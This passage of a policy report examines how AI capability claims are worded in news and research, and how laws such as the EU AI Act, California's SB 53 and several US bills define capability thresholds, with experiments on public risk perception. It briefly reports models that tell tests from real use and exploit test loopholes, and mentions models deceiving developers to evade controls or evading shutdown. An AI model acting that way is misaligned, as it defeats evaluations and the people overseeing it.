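For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), Wührl, Wright and colleagues had people with relevant degrees rate 800 pairs of statements. Each pair consisted of a finding from a paper and a version of it from science news or Twitter. In computer science, which supplied about a fifth of the pairs, the public version was more certain than the paper in 43.5% of pairs, compared with 29% to 32% in biology, medicine and psychology. The public version of computer science findings was more general in 42.9% of pairs and less general in 30.4%.

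These percentages probably overstate the problem, because Wührl and colleagues left out pairs in which the two versions were almost identical. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.15 for certainty in computer science and 0.17 for generality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the apparent changes must be noise. Across all fields, certainty changed in 60% of pairs, but it rose in about 33%, so it fell in roughly 27%.

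In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measured how often writers describe technology as if it were a person. They hid words such as "model" or "system" in each sentence and had a language model estimate whether a pronoun like "she" or one like "it" was more likely to fill the gap. They scored about 602,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, and 13,719 headlines and opening lines from news stories citing those papers. The news scored higher than the abstracts, but such wording had increased over time in the papers, with no significant increase in the news.

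According to *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), the share of abstracts on large language models containing anthropomorphic language rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Much of the anthropomorphic language in the news may therefore come from the research itself.

Human-like wording is different from exaggeration. Among Cheng's examples, a sentence saying that language models "don't actually think" scores high for human-like wording, while one crediting Google DeepMind with making models that can mimic human cognition scores low.

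### Is AI news hype?

Studies of AI news disagree about how much it hypes the technology. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often accept claims about capabilities at face value. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, researcher Felix Simon makes the same criticism, and journalism professor Marisa Porto adds that outlets rarely check later whether a product worked as described.

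*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a mostly cautious tone in 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Corvinus University of Budapest, where Vicsek works, notes that the articles rarely mentioned artificial general intelligence and usually treated it as unrealistic or exaggerated. In hindsight, some of that caution looks like a failure to see how quickly AI would improve.

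The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. It disputes that journalists systematically hyped AI, but finds that they presented its impact as inevitable. João Magalhães, a co-author of the study, argues that this portrayal served the interests of large technology companies.

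These findings are compatible because an article's tone is separate from its accuracy. An article warning that AI will soon replace all lawyers is negative about AI but may accept a developer's claims without question. To measure exaggeration, researchers would have to compare the capability claims in each article with the test results behind them, as Sumner and colleagues did for health news.

AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* warns reporters against false claims about what a tool can do, misreporting of studies, and grand phrases such as "the magic of AI". It is a checklist by researchers, not a newsroom's own rule, and reporters may not follow it. Comparing articles from before and after the checklist was published would help show whether they do. Health researchers have made this kind of comparison for press releases, and *Causal overstatements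 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports an improvement.

There is less evidence about how this language reaches policymakers. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Keller (2024) argues that lawmakers repeat industry terms they may not have had time to check, and notes that industry figures dominated the US Senate's closed meetings on AI in 2023. Keller's argument is informed opinion and does not show how often officials misunderstand the terms.

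### The case for short summaries

Developers can reasonably reply that few people will read a system card of a hundred pages or more, so somebody has to summarise it in plain words. LaCroix and colleagues also accept that communicating complex results often requires accessible language. Developers can add that they publish the caveats, including some that count against them, such as the original answers to Anthropic's staff survey.

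Publishing a caveat in a system card doesn't ensure that the public sees it. Sumner and colleagues found that caveats were rare in press releases, and that news stories were more likely to include one when the release did. Caveats did not seem to deter journalists. Among releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat about causation made the news, compared with 51% of those without. However, few releases had such a caveat, and the difference could be due to chance.

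The important caveats are often short enough to include in an announcement. METR could have added "half the time, on software tasks" to its description of what AI agents can complete. A company may still worry that a rival with a bolder announcement will get more attention, and the Dutch study suggests that this fear is sometimes justified.

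## Capability words in laws and official reports

Once a capability word is in a law, it can determine which companies must notify a regulator, admit inspectors or stop work. Lawmakers therefore need to specify who decides whether the word applies, which test that person or body should use, and what happens when the test saturates or the best models improve. Few current laws and bills specify all of this.

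### "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

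Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's preamble, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This relative standard rises as models improve, but it measures a model's rank rather than its danger. If one of the best models of 2025 can help a novice make a weapon, it can still do so in 2027, even if it no longer matches the most advanced models by then.

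The word "match" is also hard to apply. Taken literally, it excludes a model slightly behind the leader at everything. If one model leads in mathematics and another in programming, the definition doesn't specify which comparison counts. If ten models are tied at the top of a saturated benchmark, all ten match the most advanced, even if a harder test would separate them.

Article 51 avoids some of these arguments by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, though the two resulting models might be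 almost equally capable. Recital 111 also counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which could put the first model over the threshold.

The recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and says benchmarks should supplement it. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* labels the capability route "Compute threshold condition". A reader could easily conclude that the law is about the size of a training run, when the legal question is still what the model can do.

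Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for designating a model. One is benchmarks and other evaluations, including those of autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The law presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a model's popularity, as well as its ability, can count towards designation.

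The annex doesn't specify a benchmark or pass mark. The Commission can therefore stop using a saturated test without changing the law, but a provider can't know in advance what score would lead to designation.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests filling this gap by choosing a varied set of existing benchmarks and applying principal component analysis to models' scores. The study was written for the Commission's research centre and is part of its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most. With three benchmarks, a model's overall figure would be *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃, where each *z* is its score on one benchmark relative to other models and the analysis supplies the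 weights *w*.

Combining tests makes the comparison depend less on any one test. But saturated benchmarks would add little information, so evaluators would have to keep replacing them, and each replacement could change the models' ranking. Someone would also have to decide how close to the top counts as a match. Kearns's warning about such statistics also applies, since the common factor behind benchmark scores may be little more than model size. If so, the method would partly reproduce the compute threshold it was meant to supplement.

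### What the EU classification requires

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. This argument gets easier to make as better models appear, even though the older model still meets the threshold.

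Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The evaluations must use "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". These two requirements can conflict because agreeing on a standard protocol can take years and a benchmark may saturate in months.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or by persuading the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Developers following the code's safety chapter define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. So although compute determines which companies the rules cover, what those companies must do still depends on capability tests, which have the same weaknesses as the laboratories' own thresholds.

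The European Commission's guidelines (2025) explain how it interprets the Act and include an annex on training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission set full enforcement, including fines, to start on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

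Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and another company adds 3 × 10²⁴ operations of training that greatly improves the model's ability to hack computers. The addition is a quarter of the original compute, so the second company is below the threshold, however dangerous the new ability is.

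Legislators may also need to repair a definition after it takes effect. The term "safety component" in the European Union's AI Act helps decide which AI systems count as high-risk, but providers could not tell from the original wording whether their systems qualified. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the term in July 2026. That change required new legislation, but the Commission can revise the compute threshold through a delegated act, a simpler procedure.

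### California and New York

Coverage under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depends mainly on compute and revenue. Both laws define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold doesn't rise as the field advances, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations will still be a "frontier model" under these laws when it is ten years old.

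Revenue has even less to do with ability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that would have counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The draft would not have covered a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no product. The state laws would count that laboratory as a frontier developer, but not a "large" one. Revenue is still a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the required paperwork.

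Both state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm a model might cause, and require the harm to come from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped with 30 separate attacks that each killed two people, 60 people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold. The federal draft had no single-incident requirement. Its definition of "critical safety incident" was also broader and didn't depend on actual harm, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

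California's law still uses a capability term in its definition, which includes the risk that a model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't specify which experts or how to compare the help. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so each company is the first to decide what the term means in practice. The law also bans false statements about such risks. Coverage depends on compute and revenue, so the law still covers a model if the company's tests saturate, but people may no longer be able to tell from the published threshold whether the model is dangerous.

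The federal draft came from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By July it had become the FRONTIER Act, which also defined catastrophic risk by harm. The July text excluded information already public in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI foundation model (U.S. House, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That exclusion makes sense for a chemistry textbook, but it is harder to apply if a model assembles a working method from 30 papers that each contain one harmless-looking step.

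### "Superintelligence" in US bills

"Superintelligence" usually suggests an intellect far beyond any person's. Two bills in Congress set the bar much lower, at matching people.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, requires an "artificial superintelligence" to have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

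- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The bill does not define how long a "long" period is, which people a system has to match, or how to count tasks. The third item is too loose because "potentially" and "could plausibly" might fit any model that can edit its own code. It is also too strict because it requires a risk to humanity, and an evaluation is supposed to determine whether that risk exists.

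These gaps matter less than they might, because little in the bill depends directly on the word. The bill covers developers based on how much compute they use for training. Those who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would propose responses that might include nationalisation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that warns against superintelligence, praises this focus.

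The bill also defines "loss-of-control scenario" much too broadly. The term includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that writes 15 lines when the user asked for 14 would count, so the number of such incidents would mean very little unless the testers narrowed the definition.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar attaches far heavier consequences to the word. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developing either kind could bring up to 20 years in prison and, for a company, the "corporate death penalty".

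A broad range of mental work can be much less than most of it. If people do 1,000 kinds of mental work, 200 kinds spread across many fields could count as a broad range. AI systems may already match an average adult at that many, though perhaps not the best specialist in each. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a stricter standard than the one in the summary.

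Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such a system would almost certainly match people across a broad range of tasks, so if Astra did qualify as AGI, it would have been illegal under the summary's definition when it was released.

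The sponsors' summary doesn't specify a test, and developers facing prison need to know in advance what is forbidden. The sponsors could reply that a ban has to apply before anyone builds the system, and that developers would find ways around a precise test. The new cabinet-level agency they propose, which would have a board of expert advisers, could work out the details. No laboratory can safely test whether a system would succeed in disempowering humanity, so evaluators could test only for parts of that, such as hacking or evading shutdown, and would have to infer the rest.

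### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power or limit |
|---|---|---|
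| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards and possible limits on growth in capabilities |

Supporters of outside verifiers argue that fixed rules would go out of date. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the group Fathom, calls AI "hard to measure" and asks for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. Competition might produce better tests, but a developer that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a different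 framework, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading laboratories. It also warns that testing requirements will be effective only if the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

The effect of a saturated test depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the available tests leave a 20% chance that a model could help with a biological attack. The developer can release the model if the government must show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer must show that it is safe. As tests saturate and leave more uncertainty, the first rule lets through more models and the second blocks more. MONITOR's approval requirement is closer to the second rule. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan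 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Celeste Maloy, the SAFE draft's Republican sponsor, also comes closer to the second rule, saying that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release.

The SAFE draft contains the most unusual power. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make each company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or similar limits on the resources it uses to develop models. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

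A limit on growth needs a measure that stays informative as models improve. Suppose CAISI allowed a gain of up to ten percentage points a year on a certain test, and a developer tripled its model's odds of solving each problem. A model that started at 50% would rise to 75% and break the limit, while one that started at 95% would rise to about 98% and comply, despite the same improvement in its odds. The limit would therefore stop restraining developers once the test had saturated. Measures such as time horizons and pretraining loss have no ceiling at 100%, but they have the problems of scale and coverage that Kaplan and others have described.

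CAISI would also have to choose whose growth to limit. A company that is two years behind could improve very fast and still only match abilities that exist elsewhere, while a slow gain by the leader could produce an entirely new ability. A limit on each company's own growth would restrict the company that is catching up but not the leader. A limit on how far anyone may move beyond the current best would avoid this, but it would require comparable tests of every leading company's models, including those the companies use only internally. The measurement period also matters, because a gain of 12 points from one new model a year averages one point a month, but all 12 points come in the month of its release.

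Limits on inputs would be easier to check. CAISI could cap the number of chips or operations used in training, or perhaps the amount of research done by AI. But if better methods let developers get more from the same inputs, capabilities could still grow quickly. And most of the SAFE draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, when regulators would probably need a different test from any they might name today.

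### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, is meant to inform governments but creates no legal duties. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in real use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and sometimes exploit loopholes in the tests. These findings count against any rule that treats a pass or fail on one evaluation as conclusive.

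The report avoids drawing strong conclusions from weak evidence. It says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. This is accurate but, like the developers' own statements, it gives officials no probability. The UN's climate panel addresses this problem by assigning probabilities to words, so "very likely" means at least 90%. Doing the same for AI would make official claims easier to compare, although a number based on poor tests could look more certain than it is.

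### Compute thresholds against capability thresholds

Five imaginary models show where the two kinds of threshold disagree.

| Model | Training operations | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? | Matches the best models? | Can help make a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former leader | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wasteful failure | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Current leader | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
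| Efficient newcomer | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow biology model | 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Yes |

Both compute thresholds cover the harmless failure but not the newcomer or the biology model. The EU's relative standard covers the newcomer, but the former leader could use it to argue for an exemption. The standard also misses the biology model, which may not count as general-purpose. The last column is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is the hardest to fill in for real cases.

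Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test, and, unlike a test score, it has no maximum. But it becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below even the EU threshold. Training compute also leaves out better tools and extra computation during use, which can both make a finished model more capable.

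How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. Testing a harmless model only wastes some money, so a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must notify a regulator and submit to tests. It is a poor basis for a ban or a prison sentence, which need direct evidence of what the system can do. The EU's approach is sensible in this respect, because a provider can challenge the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

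A law that sets a fixed figure also needs a practical way to change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of "advanced" AI, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. This would stop an official from quietly widening the law's reach, but the 10²⁶ figure would stay in place until Congress approved a change.

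## Does the wording distort how people judge risk?

Critics of words such as "human-level" and "emergent" often assume that the words mislead people about how dangerous AI is. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Readers take the word in its wide, ordinary sense.
2. This changes what they think AI can do.
3. Their new view of AI's abilities changes how they judge its risks, or which policies they support.
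4. The change takes them further from what the evidence supports.

Each premise can be true even if the next one is false. A reader might take "human-level" to mean "as capable as a person" but already believe that AI is that capable. Another might decide that AI is more capable than they thought and still want the same laws.

Wording also affects people's support for policies less than it affects their beliefs about AI. Suppose interpreting a term broadly raises people's estimate of AI's abilities by 0.2 standard deviations, and each one-standard-deviation rise in that estimate increases support for a policy by 0.3 standard deviations. The wording then increases support by only 0.06 standard deviations, or from 50% to about 52%. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Most experiments on AI wording are much smaller,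 so they could easily miss an effect that would matter in a close vote.

No published experiment seems to have tested the words "saturated", "human-level" or "emergent". The available evidence comes from experiments on related things, such as names for the technology, human-like descriptions, alarming headlines and predicted dates.

### What people infer from a test result

*AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, from Melanie Mitchell's newsletter aiguide, warns that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. That leaves open how many readers confuse the two. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many prominent benchmarks do nothing more than mislead the public into seeing AI as human-like and shut outsiders out of the debate. It argues for distrusting such claims because the people who make them profit from them, but that doesn't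 show that readers were misled.

Some benchmark builders expect this problem. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists among its risks that users may misunderstand what it covers and may be unable to relate its scores to a system's real behaviour.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) measured a similar inference in *Human Learning about AI*. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and recorded what share of people got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success did not correlate with how hard people found them. They then rewarded 911 participants for accurately predicting ChatGPT's results. When the share of people who got a problem wrong rose by ten percentage points, participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell by about three points. A separate group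 of 222 predicted another person's results, and their predictions fell by 6.5 points for the same increase.

Participants also learned whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem. Their expectations rose more if it had solved a problem people find hard, and fell more if it had failed one people find easy. Both reactions would make sense when judging a person, but not when judging this model.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Half saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other half saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give, such as advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second. Most of the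 chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes probably put some parents off a good tool.

These experiments are good evidence that people generalise too much from single successes and failures. A model that passes a bar exam may seem able to do a lawyer's job, and one that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may seem unable to do anything difficult. But participants saw results without labels, and calling a result "human-level" might not change what people already infer from it. Researchers could test this by describing the same result to some readers as "human-level" and to others as "better than the average of 12 doctors on 200 scans".

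### Names and human-like descriptions

The name of a technology affects people's general impression of it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues randomly assigned one of ten terms to each of 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom. The term explained 18% of the variation in how competent people thought the technology was, and 14% of the variation in how human-like they thought it was. "Artificial intelligence" was rated high for competence, but so were "computer" and "computer program". "Decision support system" and "sophisticated statistical model" were rated much lower.

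The effect largely disappeared when the questions became specific. The same participants compared the technology with people on 13 tasks, using a five-point scale from "worse than a human" to "better than a human". No term's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". Ratings for "computer program" differed by 0.01 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.26. Ratings varied far more by task and were 1.7 points higher for identifying faces than for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with people may have led participants to treat every term as "not a human".

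In their second experiment, 622 people read about a manager or an automated system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated employees' phone calls. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Of the six automated systems, people trusted the statistical model most to evaluate calls and least to assign maintenance. So an impressive-sounding name doesn't necessarily make people trust a system more.

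Human-like descriptions have had less effect than critics expected. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary products, such as two personal assistants or two tutoring apps. One product in each pair, picked at random, was described in human-like terms and the other more literally. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. Some kinds of wording may still matter. In the first of the two studies, when the choice was about personal trust, people chose the product described as thinking or knowing things about 57% of the time. Inie and colleagues conclude that the type of product, combined with the kind of wording, has more influence than human-like wording in general.

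*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more realistic texts. Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. One version of the articles described how models "think", for example, while the other described the mechanisms behind them. The analysis included 718 people who read about either language models or recommendation systems, and another 97 who read unedited articles about AI catastrophes.

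The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that there is an effect and that there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, they can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. The table shows the results for 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether AI will match doctors and teachers.

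| Subject of the articles | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 7 | 5 | 1 (weak) |
| Recommendation systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Both combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The one weak effect was on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

This is the strongest evidence against the second premise, but it has limits. By the usual standard, an experiment with groups of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Hou and colleagues also point out that repeated exposure might have more influence than a single reading. More importantly for capability claims, both versions made the same claims about the technology, describing the models' "runaway success" and saying that nobody fully understood them. The experiment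 shows that replacing human-like verbs makes little immediate difference, but it didn't test replacing "human-level" with an exact score.

The catastrophe articles made readers less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. The second change is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and these readers had no comparison group. Still, an article's content probably affects readers more than its style does.

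Dreyfuss and Raux did find that presentation could change decisions. In a smaller experiment, 117 participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on problems that people find easy and 23% of the time on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described with active verbs, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a neutral "black box".

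For ten easy and ten hard problems, using the AI for everything would produce about 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. This loss is small, but it could be serious if the easy problems were safety checks. The researchers changed the wording and the design together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the wording.

### From beliefs about AI to risk and policy

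*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, the existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

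The rating covered how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so it combined the second and third premises. The headlines also made explicit claims about danger, so the effect came from their message rather than an ambiguous word.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from existing problems such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In one experiment, people seemed to see immediate harms as less serious after reading about extinction, but the next experiment did not confirm this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like AI, points out that the result concerns individuals. Talk of extinction might still affect which problems governments and funders choose to work on.

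A longer discussion can change opinions more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the result can't be applied to the general public or to the effect of a single word in a headline.

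Greater concern does not always change policy views. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults and told some of them that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who saw any of these dates were, on average, more concerned about technological unemployment than those who saw no date, but they were no more likely to support a universal basic income, money for retraining or limits on automation. Earlier dates did not generally cause more concern than later ones.

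Null results can be exaggerated too. The university's own news story was headlined *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, but the study found only that forecasts barely changed how much people worried. The story first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. If so, a claim that AI is nearly "human-level" might also have little effect on readers who don't believe it.

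The subject of a message may affect people's concern more than the size or timing of the danger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern grows when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and mental health problems. Some of the researchers work for organisations that run public campaigns, so an independent replication would be useful.

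Surveys find that people who see AI as risky want stricter rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 US survey that perceived risk predicted support for both slowing and banning advanced AI.

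These associations can't show that changing someone's view of AI would change their politics. A person who already distrusts large companies might both call AI risky and support regulation. Menon and Zhang's experiment increased concern without changing support for the policies they asked about. But those policies were mostly about jobs, and people who came to fear a catastrophe might react differently.

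### How to tell distortion from correction

An experiment can show that a word changed someone's opinion without showing that the new opinion is worse. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, then reads that a model is "expert-level" in virology and raises the estimate to 10%. The phrase has misled the reader if the evidence supports 2%, but it has brought the reader closer to the truth if the evidence supports 15%, even if the reader misunderstood it. The fourth premise therefore requires a measure of risk that doesn't depend on how people react to the wording.

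Nobody has such a measure for AI catastrophes, but one partial substitute is to check whether people's judgments are consistent. If people trust the same system more when it is called an "algorithm" than when it is called "artificial intelligence", at least one group is misjudging it, unless the two names reasonably suggested different systems to them. This test also can't show which group is wrong.

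Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, studied another substitute, a system with known limits. The car could control its speed and stay in its lane but needed an attentive driver at all times. According to The Roanoke Star's *New Research Indicates Marketing of Driver Assist Technologies May Be Misleading* (2020), half of the 90 participants were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received information that emphasized its capabilities and convenience. The others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received information that put more emphasis on its limits. Both groups received the same basic safety information about the same car.

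Nearly everyone understood that they had to keep paying attention, but the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the system and more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. After about 35 minutes of driving, many of the differences remained, and some people had become more confident that the car could handle situations beyond its abilities. This study is the best evidence for all four premises together, because the researchers could compare people's beliefs with what the car could do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the name, since the training also differed in tone and emphasis.

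Experience can eventually correct the beliefs created by an exaggerated description. Singer and Jenness cite an earlier study in which 51 people read an accurate, incomplete or incorrect description of an adaptive cruise control system, then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate. Those who read an overstated description started with high trust but ended with the lowest trust of any group. Overstatement can therefore lead people to trust a system too much at first and too little later. Experience is less likely to correct beliefs about rare dangers, because most users never encounter them.

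Researchers can check some risk judgments against later events. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski et al., 2026) reports that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that estimate is accurate, about one worker in five will lose a job to it in that time. However, it is often hard to tell whether AI caused a particular layoff.

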